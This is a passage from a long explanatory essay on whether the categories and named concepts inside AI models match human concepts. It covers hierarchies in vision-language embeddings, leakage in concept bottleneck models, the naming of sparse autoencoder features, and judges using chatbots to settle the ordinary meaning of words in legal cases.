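They were troubled by how often notes carried codes for "other" or "unspecified" conditions. One coder said the job is to be as specific as possible, partly because insurers are then more likely to pay. A model trained on these notes could learn to use the vague codes too often.

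As with the sharks, we can't tell from the audit what is at fault. A coder may have been careless, a doctor may not have recorded enough, or ICD-9 may have lacked a suitable code. Nobody went back to the notes to find out. But the World Health Organization made the codes more specific in the next version, ICD-10, which suggests the hierarchy was part of the problem.

Boggust and colleagues interviewed only seven experts across the two groups, for 30 to 60 minutes each. The interviews show that specialists can use the method to find things worth investigating, but the researchers didn't test whether it works better than other methods.

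They also acknowledge that membership in the graph is all or nothing, and that one official hierarchy can't represent every doctor's views. They suggest weighting each link by how strongly the concept belongs to its parent.

### Extracting a model's own hierarchy

Researchers can infer a hierarchy from a model's embeddings and compare it with an ontology, instead of testing the model against a ready-made hierarchy. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 models, including several versions of CLIP, in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*. Such models have one encoder for pictures and another for text, and place both in the same space, so a picture of a cat should lie near the words "a photo of a cat".

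Their program averages the embeddings of each class and joins the two closest classes under a new parent, which it places at their average. It repeats this until everything belongs to a single tree, then names each parent after the WordNet concept with the nearest embedding. The tree built from one model's pictures joined birds with deer under the name "avifaunal", which means relating to the birds of a region.

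Schwalbe and colleagues check a tree by looking for each of its parent-child links in the ontologies SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago. A link scores 1 if the child is one or two steps below the parent in the ontology, less if it is further down, and 0 if no path leads from parent to child. "Animal" to "canine" scores 1 because it skips only "mammal", while "canine" to "equine" scores 0.

Schwalbe and colleagues report a trade-off between how accurately a model classifies and how human-like its trees are. Over 156 combinations of model, dataset and type of embedding, the correlation between accuracy and agreement with SUMO was −0.46. But the datasets could explain much of this. One of them consists of 200 kinds of bird, so any grouping of its classes will largely agree with an ontology. Its trees scored about 0.98 against SUMO, even when the classes were embedded from text and accuracy was only 4%.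 The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are much easier to tell apart, but they include both animals and vehicles, and their trees scored about 0.81. When the results are averaged by model, the trade-off disappears. The trees from the most accurate model, a version of SigLIP, also agreed best with SUMO and Yago.

It is also unclear which tree should count as the model's. The trees from a model's image encoder and text encoder differed about as much as two random trees would. The text trees matched the ontologies slightly better, by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, but classification from text was 22 percentage points less accurate.

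The trees also don't describe very well how the models classify. Schwalbe and colleagues had a program classify pictures by starting at the top of the tree and moving to the closest child category at each step. This kept 94% of the model's normal accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only 26% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An auditor who approved the ImageNet tree would therefore have learned little about the model's answers. Letting the program stop when no child was close enough made it more likely to return a correct general category, much as the language-model researcher had proposed with "artist".

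### Does forcing agreement cost accuracy?

A model can be made to match a chosen hierarchy more closely, but how much accuracy it loses seems to depend on the method. Schwalbe and colleagues trained a small network to move a model's finished embeddings so that their distances matched a chosen tree. When they steered four models towards the closest valid trees in SUMO, the distance to the target fell by 11% to 29%, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. One version of CLIP went from 95.8% to 84.2% accuracy, so it made nearly four times as many mistakes.

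The drop in accuracy probably came from moving the embeddings at all, rather than from the human hierarchy itself. In another test, the target was the model's own tree with two classes swapped at random, and CLIP's accuracy fell almost as far, to 85.8%.

Training a model towards a hierarchy can also improve a score without improving the model. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that earlier methods had lowered the average severity of mistakes largely by adding many mild ones. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes of severity 10. If training adds 100 mistakes of severity 2, the average falls to 6, even though all the serious mistakes remain. Average severity should therefore be reported with the number of mistakes.

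Gentler methods have done better. In *LCA-on-the-Line*, Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) retrained only the final layer of several image classifiers, training them to give some probability to classes close to the right one in WordNet. Accuracy barely changed on ordinary ImageNet pictures but rose by 1 to 6 points on drawings, sculptures and other unusual versions of the same objects. A hierarchy built by clustering a model's own features gave a similar but somewhat smaller improvement, so some of the benefit must come from using any sensible hierarchy of similar classes, whether or not people wrote it.

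In *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models*, He, Tan and Peng (2026) trained two small models to match the embeddings of a specialist biology model while they learned to name plants and animals. Matching the embeddings raised species accuracy by 0.7 to 2.9 points over the same training without it, and made the models' answers more consistent from kingdom down to species. On four-option questions about animals, the better model still named the right species only 49% of the time, and was right at every level only 24% of the time.

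The broadest gains come from a project that used people's judgments instead of an ontology. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, fitted a model to people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures, used it to label many more sets of three, and trained other models on those labels. One model that had placed lizards near plants and fruit of similar colour and texture placed them near other animals after this training. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests in which models learned new classes from a single example each. It also rose for every model on a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

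A model that matches people's judgments in this way may not match an ontology. Whales look like fish, so a model trained on people's similarity judgments might place them closer to sharks, which would be useful to the lifeguard but not to the fisheries inspector.

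## Does a named concept inside a model mean what its name says?

A model can group things as people do even if no single part of it stands for "animal" or "vehicle". Some developers want parts that do stand for such concepts, so they label parts of a model with human words and show users the outputs. But a part labeled "young" may carry other information as well, even if its output nearly always matches who is young.

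### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. Given a photograph of a bird, the first step predicts a fixed list of named concepts, such as "striped chest" and "white throat". The second step, often a simple weighted sum, uses those predictions to pick the species. If the first step misses the stripes, a user can switch "striped chest" on and the model recalculates its answer. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that the same design underlies systems in which a language model answers fixed questions about a case and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

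The user usually sees "young: yes", while the second step receives a number such as 0.9 or 0.7, and the difference between those numbers can carry extra information. Researchers call this leakage. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, illustrate it with a model that predicts whether a celebrity in a photograph is a man or a woman. The model's "young" unit also encodes the name of a basketball team that appears in the picture, which raises the score for "male". Leakage is more likely when developers train the two steps together, because the first step can then learn to pass on whatever helps the second.

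### Measuring leakage

*CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for these models, uses a leakage score that comes from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). For each concept, the score is

leakage = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*, *y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

Here *y* is the right answer, *c* is the true yes-or-no label for the concept, and *ĉ* is the model's prediction of that label. *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, and *I*(*c*, *y*) is how much learning *c* reduces it. The score is therefore how much more the prediction reduces that uncertainty than the true label would, as a share of *H*(*y*).

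Suppose that half the people in a set of photographs are men, half are young, and age and sex are unrelated. *H*(*y*) is then 1 bit and *I*(*c*, *y*) is 0. The "young" unit outputs 0.2 for every older person, 0.9 for a young person beside a team name and 0.7 for any other young person. In these photographs, all the young men and none of the young women stand beside a team name. With a cut-off of 0.5, the unit classifies everyone correctly as young or older. But its output is 0.9 for every young man and 0.7 for every young woman, so a person's sex can be read from it in half the photographs, and leakage is 0.5.

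The subtraction can hide leakage. If youth did help to predict the answer, a unit that often predicted youth wrongly would lose some of that information, and the loss could cancel what the unit gained from team names. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* by measuring how much the predictions add about the answer when all the true labels are already known, written *I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*). They train one classifier on the true labels and another on the labels and predictions together, then compare how well the two predict the answer. On synthetic data, the estimates mostly fell, as they should, when the researchers put in less leakage, but a few were negative, which is impossible for a real amount of information.

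Both measures treat a yes-or-no label as the whole meaning of the word. Suppose a "bald" unit gave 0.9 for a bare scalp and 0.6 for a receding hairline. It would count as leaking if the difference helped predict the answer, although the degree of baldness is surely part of what "bald" means. Graded labels, such as the share of people who call each man bald, would make the comparison fairer.

Debole and colleagues used a different test. They gave a simple classifier only the concepts that ought to help least with the answer, then added the rest one by one. If the classifier does better with the model's predicted concepts than with the true ones, the predictions must be leaking. They compared a standard model, which learned its concepts from human labels, with four models that learned from the output of systems that handle both images and text. The scores run from 0 (no leakage) to 1:

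| Source of the concept labels | Celebrity faces | Birds | Computer-drawn shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (standard model) | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA's yes-or-no answers | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| CLIP similarity scores (LaBo) | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| CLIP similarity scores (LF-CBM) | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Grounding DINO's labels (VLG-CBM) | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Human labels did not prevent leakage, and machine labels often made it much worse on faces and shapes. Label quality is probably part of the reason. Measured against the human labels, the best machine labels had 97% precision and 90% recall for birds, but only 69% and 67% for faces. All five models still told men from women with an F1 of at least 0.95, so a developer who checked only the final answers would not have noticed a problem.

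The low leakage scores for birds offer only limited reassurance, because the two models that scored 0.01 also had the least accurate concepts, at 0.25 compared with 0.91 for the standard model. A unit can leak little because it carries hardly any information. The accuracy scores of 0.25 are also puzzling, since guessing should give 0.5 on the usual version of that scale.

### The case for leakage

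*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the usual view, that leakage makes a model harder to interpret and correct. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that banning leakage would make most of these models useless. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If "scales" is not on the list, a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles, so the missing information has to reach the answer some other way.

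He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra part of the model must hold all the information in the input that the answer requires but the listed concepts leave out (sufficiency). The information the model uses about each listed concept must stay in the part that a user changes when correcting that concept (localisation).

His main example is a "hybrid" model for identifying birds, with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units. It identified the species 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model with almost no leakage, and predicted the named concepts about equally well. During training, he penalised the hybrid for wrong answers when all the named concepts had their true values. With this penalty, an average of 4.3 of the five units with the most weight for each species were the same as in the low-leakage model. Two low-leakage models that started from different random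 numbers shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the low-leakage model.

The gain in accuracy is large, and few people would choose a model that is wrong more than half the time because its explanations are purer. But the hybrid keeps its extra information mainly in units without names, so its "striped chest" unit can still mean striped chest. The gain therefore helps justify models that openly use more information than they display, but it does much less to justify a "young" unit that also encodes information about a basketball team.

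Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions. That model may lack facts it needs, but a user can still trace each of its answers to the listed concepts. With the hybrid, a user can't tell whether the named concepts or the 500 other units decided a particular case.

### What happens when someone corrects a concept

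Correcting a model's concept values is a practical test of the defence. If a concept's name is accurate, correcting a wrong value should usually help. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when the list of concepts is incomplete, but in his experiments the penalty made them respond again.

He also co-authored *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which finds his conditions too weak. The paper proves that a correction can increase the average error by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. This can happen because the second step may have learned to compensate for the first step's mistakes. Suppose a model often detects stripes on blurred chests that have none, and its unnamed units have learned to compensate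 for blurred pictures. If a user deletes the stripes, the compensation remains and moves the answer too far the other way.

They then trained hybrids on photographs of birds with 80 different lists of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Without any penalty, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss (a measure of error) by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting them all lowered it by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss was at some point higher than before any corrections. A second penalty, on any single correction that increases the loss, reduced that share to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

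The 91.2% sounds worse than it is, because an order counts as harmful however small the rise. The worst point averaged only 0.0054 above the start with the first penalty, and 0.0004 with both. But these are averages over many pictures and could hide large errors on a few. Users will rarely correct all 50 concepts, so the results partway through matter more to them than the final result.

Skirzyński and colleagues found much larger effects in a task with a known right answer. They generated pictures of fictional robots called Glorps and Drents, which differ in body parts such as the shape of their feet, and trained concept bottleneck models to tell them apart. An ordinary network without named concepts was right 88% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of the basic concept model before and after perfect corrections:

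| List of concepts | No corrections | At most one per robot | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Concepts that annotators would list from a sample | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| The same sample-based list, with labels from CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| A list that a language model wrote | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% |

In the last two rows, giving the model true information lowered its accuracy. To find out why, the team rounded each prediction to the model's own yes-or-no answer, so 0.9 became 1 and 0.2 became 0. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though rounding corrected no errors. The model had been relying on the exact numbers, which any correction erased. Another design, which represents each concept with more than one number, stayed at about 85% accuracy with these two lists but also gained nothing from corrections.

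The second row shows the effect of an incomplete list. The annotators' sample contained only six of the ten kinds of foot, and correcting concepts could not add the other four. With every concept corrected, the model got 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet right and 92% of the rest.

How much corrections help also depends on who makes them. A simulated expert and a language model were each right about 80% of the concepts, but the expert achieved 42% of the possible gain and the language model only 11%. Most of the language model's mistakes were about whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

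Named concepts work much better when their definitions are exact and the list is complete. Skirzyński and colleagues also had models check Sudoku grids, using one concept for each row, column and block that must contain all nine digits. A concept such as "row 5 contains every digit once" leaves little room for disagreement about its meaning. On clear images, the basic concept model could handle 80% of the grids without help while meeting a target of 99% accuracy, compared with 3% for the ordinary network.

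### How sparse autoencoder features get their names

A sparse autoencoder takes the numbers inside a trained model, rewrites them as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and learns to rebuild the original numbers from those features. It isn't given a list of concepts, and nothing in its training ties a feature to a word. According to *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), people often name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, or by comparing pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. Others have a language model propose a description and test it.

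The examples that activate a feature most strongly are a poor guide to the boundary of its category, just as typical members are a poor guide to the boundary of any category. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, show the four pictures that most strongly activated a feature they had matched to "sports ball". All four were about tennis, and one had no visible ball. For a feature matched to "orange upperparts" on birds, three of the top four pictures showed birds with orange underparts, so "orange bird" would have been a better name.

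One human concept can also split over several features. "Striped belly" may become one feature for stripes and another for bellies, neither of which matches the phrase by itself. A general feature can also stay off in cases that a narrower one covers, which researchers call absorption. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time, so once it has a "corgi" feature, it can use one fewer by leaving "dog" off whenever a corgi appears. The "dog" feature then covers every dog except corgis, and someone who looked only at its strongest examples would probably never notice.

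### Features tested against human annotations

Klotz and colleagues studied how well features match concepts that people have labeled in pictures. They trained autoencoders on the internal activations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The human labels covered 312 attributes, such as a spotted breast, in photographs of birds, and 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes.

Because a concept can be split across several features, the team matched each label to a set of up to three. Their program picks the feature that best fits the labelled pictures, sets aside the pictures that feature covers, and looks for another to fit the rest. It stops when a new feature no longer raises the F1 score. Suppose that annotators marked 10 of 100 birds as striped. One feature is active for six of these and for no other bird, which gives an F1 of 0.75. Another is active for the remaining four and for one plain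 bird. Using both features raises F1 to 0.95, because they cover all ten striped birds with one mistake. Having more features to choose from also produces more chance matches, so the team subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

Even a good match could come from some other regularity in the pictures. If most of the spotted birds belong to one species, a feature for that species will match "spotted breast" fairly well. The team therefore used an image generator to change one attribute and leave the rest of the picture alone, giving a plain bird a spotted breast or removing an umbrella from a street. After discarding failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. They scored the response as

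response = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

where each Δ is the change in the share of pictures for which at least one of the matched features is active. If the "spotted" features switch on in 60% of pairs and the "plain" features switch off in 50%, the response is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. The maximum is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, where the edits only remove things.

They tested four types of autoencoder, each with 128 to 4,096 features. For birds and CLIP, the results were as follows:

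| Type | Number of features with the best match | Response to edits as features increase |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply |
| BatchTopK | 512 | closely follows the match |
| Matryoshka | 256 | closely follows the match |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | stays roughly level |

On everyday scenes, all four types of autoencoder matched the labels better as they grew to roughly 512 to 1,024 features, then levelled off. The response also rose at first but declined in the larger autoencoders for every type except Matryoshka. Matryoshka's match score rose from 0.34 with 256 features to 0.40 with 2,048 when a set could contain up to ten features, and its response was also best at 2,048. The declines were milder with DINOv2 than with CLIP.

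The split between matching and response probably arises because features get narrower as their number grows. In three of the four types, about 32 features are active for each picture. The average feature is therefore active for a quarter of the pictures when there are 128 features, and for fewer than 1% when there are 4,096. A few narrow features can fit the labelled pictures closely by picking out particular species or backgrounds that tend to occur with the attribute. There is no reason for such features to switch on when someone adds spots to a different bird. Klotz and colleagues demonstrate the split but not this cause.

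The edits were also imperfect, and reviewers doing a blind second check rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter. Features for attributes that were not meant to change also switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. At that rate, changing a bird's breast would switch the features for about one in five of its other attributes, though the team calls this low. The generator may have altered those attributes, or the features may respond to the wrong things.

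No autoencoder performed nearly as well as a simple classifier trained directly on the image model's numbers. If no feature fits a concept, the model may still hold the information in some other form. Before relying on a feature's name, an auditor should check how the feature responds to an edit as well as how closely it matches the labels. A moderate number of features seems safer.

### A concept missing from the list

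A list of concepts may describe each item correctly and still be incomplete. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect some of these gaps.

Their example is a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. On a round Earth, going down shortens both, which the traveller can't make sense of without a concept of depth. On a globe with a radius of 1, someone on the equator is 1.57 from each pole along the surface. Halfway to the centre, each distance is 0.79, measured along the smaller sphere at that depth.

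The method measures the similarity between two named concepts on a scale from −1 to 1. It then measures each concept's similarity to an unnamed feature found by a sparse autoencoder, and multiplies these two numbers. The sign of the product is the expected sign of the similarity between the named concepts. If the polar distances have similarities of −0.6 and −0.5 to depth, the product is +0.3, so they should rise and fall together. But they are opposed, so the pair has a "frustration" of 0.3. When several features clash with a pair, the method uses the largest product.

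Parisini and colleagues give more weight to differences that affect the model's answer. They simulated a search for treasure 50 times on a round Earth and 50 times on a flat one. The weighted score was higher on the round Earth (*p* = 0.005), while an unweighted version didn't reliably distinguish the two (*p* = 0.12). They also report frustration in real language and image tasks, where adding the missing concept changed how the model arranged the old ones.

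A low score does not show that a list is complete. On the flat Earth, depth still affects how far away the treasure is, but it has no connection with the polar distances, so the score isn't designed to detect it. A high score doesn't prove there is a gap either, because three quantities can all be opposed to one another. If someone divides each day between sleep, work and leisure, more of one generally means less of the others, so the score could flag leisure as missing from a list of sleep and work, even though it can be calculated from those two. The method can direct a specialist to a feature worth examining, but the specialist still has to work out what it is and name it.

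### Training features to fit an ontology

Developers can avoid having to find names for features by training them to fit a chosen list. Yang and colleagues did this with GPT-2, a small, early language model, and an ontology of six relations between people and facts, such as birth city and university. After training an autoencoder in the ordinary way, they trained one reserved feature for each relation to become active only for questions about that relation, and left 10,000 other features free.

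To test whether these features controlled the answers, the researchers turned one relation's feature off and another's on. After such a swap, the model might answer a question about someone's birth date with the name of a university. Swaps succeeded 94.8% of the time. With 20 relations and two-step questions, such as who is the classmate of Barbara's mentor, swaps succeeded four times as often as with an ordinary autoencoder.

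A successful swap is stronger evidence than a list of examples, because it shows that the feature does what its name suggests. But the questions came from a few templates about 1,000 invented people, and relations such as "birth date" have much clearer boundaries than categories such as "young" or "furniture". Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the match between features and relations comes from their training and need not reflect how GPT-2 arranges its own information. Their labels are useful for controlling the model but don't show that it already had those categories.

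Other designs add a hierarchy. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) places general features such as "dog" above finer ones such as "corgi", and *TaxoSAE* (2026) arranges features in levels joined by "is a" links. Either design might keep the "dog" feature from missing corgis, but strict links would conflict with people's judgments in cases like Hampton's car seats.

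### How people use named concepts

Even an accurate concept is of little use if people read its name differently or ignore it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, with the help of concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The other group sorted photographs of two species of sparrow, with concepts such as "striped chest". Each participant judged ten items and received one of four levels of help:

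| Help from the model | Correct on emails | Correct on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that the user could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences among the last three rows were not statistically significant in either task. The model was right about eight of each person's ten items, so anyone who accepted all its answers would have scored 80%. Seeing the concepts did help with emails that the model got wrong. People who saw them got 68% of these emails right, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

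People's changes to the concepts give some idea of how they read the labels. When a concept disagreed with the dataset's annotation, participants changed it 22% of the time for emails and 33% for birds. When it agreed, they changed it 9% of the time for emails and 5% for birds. The better result for birds makes sense, because it is easier to see whether a chest has stripes than to decide whether an email applies "time pressure". Even for birds, people left two-thirds of the mismatched concepts unchanged, and about a third of those who could change concepts never did. They may have disagreed with the annotation, overlooked the mismatch or not bothered.

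With birds, people were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. With emails, accuracy was similar either way (82% and 83%). Excluding people who never changed a concept, the group with adjustable concepts scored 86% on birds, significantly more than the 79% scored by people who saw only the answer. More attentive people may be more likely to make changes, which would explain some of the gap. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it, because the same exclusion did not improve the result for emails.

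On emails, people were about equally confident at every level of help. On birds, people with adjustable concepts were more confident than people with no help (a median of 4 against 3 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they were also more accurate. Trust in the model may have fallen slightly. People who changed concepts agreed less strongly that the model could outperform a novice than people who saw only its answer. Users who can see a model's mistakes have good reason to trust it less, but this was one question out of eight, so the evidence is weak.

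The bird task was easier than everyday use would be, because the researchers picked photographs in which all the concepts were visible. Their dataset assigns attributes to whole species, so a bird seen from behind can carry the label "striped breast". The label therefore means something like "belongs to a species with a striped breast". A user who took the name literally and switched the concept off because the breast was hidden would contradict the annotation, even though they had described the picture correctly.

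Both tasks used only six concepts. Bogani and colleagues chose six to keep the effort manageable, citing a 2023 study by Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues that suggested people may find long lists impractical. Bogani's team didn't test other numbers, so the results don't show how many concepts people can handle, but the limit is probably far below the hundreds used in many research models. According to Debole and colleagues, some published models for birds have used up to ten thousand.

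Earlier user studies often found that people considered such explanations informative and easy to interpret, but most didn't measure whether people made better decisions. Bogani and colleagues describe two exceptions, with 13 and 15 people per group. In the smaller one, which used blackjack, changing concepts seemed to help when the model was less accurate. Participants had to use a sliding scale to set yes-or-no facts, such as whether the dealer's cards were worth ten, and may not have known what a middle value meant.

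Bogani and colleagues did not have participants apply the labels before seeing the model's predictions, so we can't tell how many of the changes to the email concepts corrected the model and how many reflected a different idea of "time pressure". A survey in which people mark which emails apply time pressure, without seeing any predictions, would show how far users and annotators agree about the term.

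## Machine categories in courts, content moderation and business data

Some judges, online platforms and companies now ask language models whether a term in a contract, content rule or database covers a particular case. The answers can affect who pays for an accident or which posts stay online, but the people who rely on them can rarely check them against a survey of how people use the term.

### "Landscaping" and "physically restrained"

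James Snell, a landscaper, installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's backyard and later faced a lawsuit alleging that he had installed it negligently. His insurer refused to defend him, and the trial court sided with the insurer because the accident did not arise from "landscaping" as the policy used the word, according to Branch (2024), writing for a US federal appeals court. The job also included a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap, according to EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024), which reproduces part of a separate opinion by Kevin Newsom, one of the appeal judges.

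Newsom saw nothing "particularly 'landscaping'-y" in photographs of the work, as LawProse quotes him. He also asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Its reply, given in Corbo's *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2026), described altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", with examples that included planting trees and installing paths, fences and water features. When asked about the trampoline, both ChatGPT and Google's Bard indicated that installing one might count as landscaping, according to Greenberg Traurig's *11th Circuit Concurrence Makes 'Modest Proposal'*. The court decided the appeal without settling what the word meant.

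Newsom tried chatbots mainly because they learn from a large and varied body of text. He mentioned Hemingway novels, doctoral dissertations, gossip rags and comment threads, and inferred that a model can predict how ordinary people use words. He also saw problems with the alternatives, since judges who cite a dictionary rarely explain why they picked one definition over another, and courts lack the time and money to survey the public in every case. A judge can question a chatbot cheaply and publish both the question and the answer, as Newsom did.

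He asked judges only to "consider" whether models "might" help, and AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* presents them as extra evidence alongside dictionaries. This use is much more limited than what *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a critical law review article, calls "generative interpretation", in which a model, instead of a judge, interprets the contract or statute.

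In September 2024 Newsom tried again with the phrase "physically restrained." Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber physically restrained anyone. A robber named Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier and forced him to empty the register, according to the opinion on FindLaw. Rosenbaum (2024), writing for the court, explained that an earlier decision controlled the outcome. In a separate opinion, Newsom observed that no reputable dictionary defines the phrase, so he asked language models what it meant. Greenberg Traurig's *Sequel Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024) describes how he repeated the query as a small experiment. Repeating one question shows how much a model's answers vary by chance, but not whether a different wording would change them.

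Newsom acknowledged that models learn little from people whose speech never reaches the internet, and that lawyers could hunt for a prompt that gives the answer they want. When he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", it mentioned only the sled and left out the two other senses in the Merriam-Webster dictionary: a steep decline and, in some regions, a stocking cap.

### 138 insurance claims in nine wordings

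*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers about ordinary meaning match ordinary people's. It used 138 hypothetical insurance claims that an earlier team had shown to 1,338 native English speakers in the United States. In one, a policy covers a car's accessories while they are in or on the car, and an accident damages a GPS unit that was inside. People said whether the policy covered the loss or answered "can't decide". Each claim received about 30 answers.

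The researchers put each claim to 15 models in nine wordings. The simplest was a "yes or no" question about whether the policy covered the claimant. Others reversed the options, added a "not", or had the model agree or disagree with a statement. For each answer, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" (or to the lettered options) as its first word.

With the plain question, three models gave the same verdict on all 138 claims and three more did so on at least 127. Small changes in wording also had large effects. Replacing "do you agree that he is covered" with "do you agree that he is not covered" caused a 44-percentage-point change in the share of claims that Llama-70B treated as covered, and a 46-point change for its instruction-tuned version. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a claim produced the same verdict under all nine wordings.

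That last figure makes the models look worse than they would be in most uses. A model that tends to say "yes" to everything will contradict itself when the question is reversed, so the figure partly counts that tendency a second time. Under one wording, the model had to say whether it disagreed that the claimant was not covered, which would confuse many people too. The human participants were not given the nine wordings, so the study has no human benchmark for consistency. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 claims. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, models were unanimous only 33% of the time.

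A judge who asks one plain question may avoid the worst of this, but a lawyer who wants a particular answer can try several prompts and show the court only the one that produced it. Critics call this prompt shopping.

GPT-4's answers to the plain question also matched people's answers most closely. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policy covered each claim (*R*² = 0.60). The tuned Llama-70B reached 0.52, and no other model exceeded 0.27. Under one of the more convoluted wordings, the tuned Llama-70B tended to favour coverage more for claims where people favoured it less.

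Purushothama and colleagues used the human answers to choose a cut-off for turning GPT-4's probabilities into verdicts. The verdicts matched the majority on 83% of claims, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". A court would not have those human answers, so it would probably see a little less agreement than 83%. But even a perfect model could not have reached an *R*² of 1, because the measured share varies by chance, by about 9 percentage points when 30 people answer and opinion is evenly split.

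Some of GPT-4's mistakes were large. One policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from "an internal source, such as a burst pipe". The claimant, an artist, had filled a bathtub with paint, and the tub cracked and leaked through the floor. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did. The question focused on the term "internal source", which arguably includes a bathtub, but people may have decided against coverage because the leak was paint rather than water.

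### The case for asking a model

An imperfect model can still be useful to a judge if it improves on what the judge would otherwise do. In a separate study of past American cases, which Purushothama and colleagues describe, the legal scholar Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of items, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez concluded that models can track the public's consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should be cautious about a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when. Both points are reasonable, but the comparison with courts seems the fairer test of accuracy, because judges' intuitions about ordinary meaning are fallible too. However, it leaves out the danger that courts consulting the same model would tend to repeat the same mistakes, whereas judges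 now make different ones from one another.

Two other studies support the case with the word "vehicle", Hart's example. Both used a survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, which asked about 2,800 people whether a bus, a bicycle, a skateboard and other things were vehicles. McAdams and Engel (2024) found that some prompts failed to reproduce the human answers, and that the best one asked GPT about beliefs and had it answer on a rating scale. They identified this prompt by comparing its results with the survey. A judge interpreting a word without such a survey, such as "landscaping", would have to assume that the prompt that worked for "vehicle" also works for that word.

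Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o simulate all 2,835 participants, each with a realistic demographic profile. The simulated and human answers did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.915). This is encouraging but does not prove that there is no difference, and the statistical test compares overall distributions, which can look alike even when answers to particular items don't match. "Vehicle" is also an unusually easy word for a model, because lawyers have argued since 1958 about whether Hart's rule bans bicycles and roller skates, and the training text probably contains many discussions of the survey's examples.

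Newsom's main reason rests on the assumption that a model trained on a great deal of ordinary writing can show how people use words. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) warn against relying on chatbots for this, and Purushothama and colleagues share their doubts. When someone asks what "landscaping" means, the model probably draws more on text about the word, such as dictionary entries and forum posts, than on the many sentences in which gardeners use it. If so, its answer is closer to a summary of dictionaries than to a survey, and its agreement with a dictionary adds little evidence.

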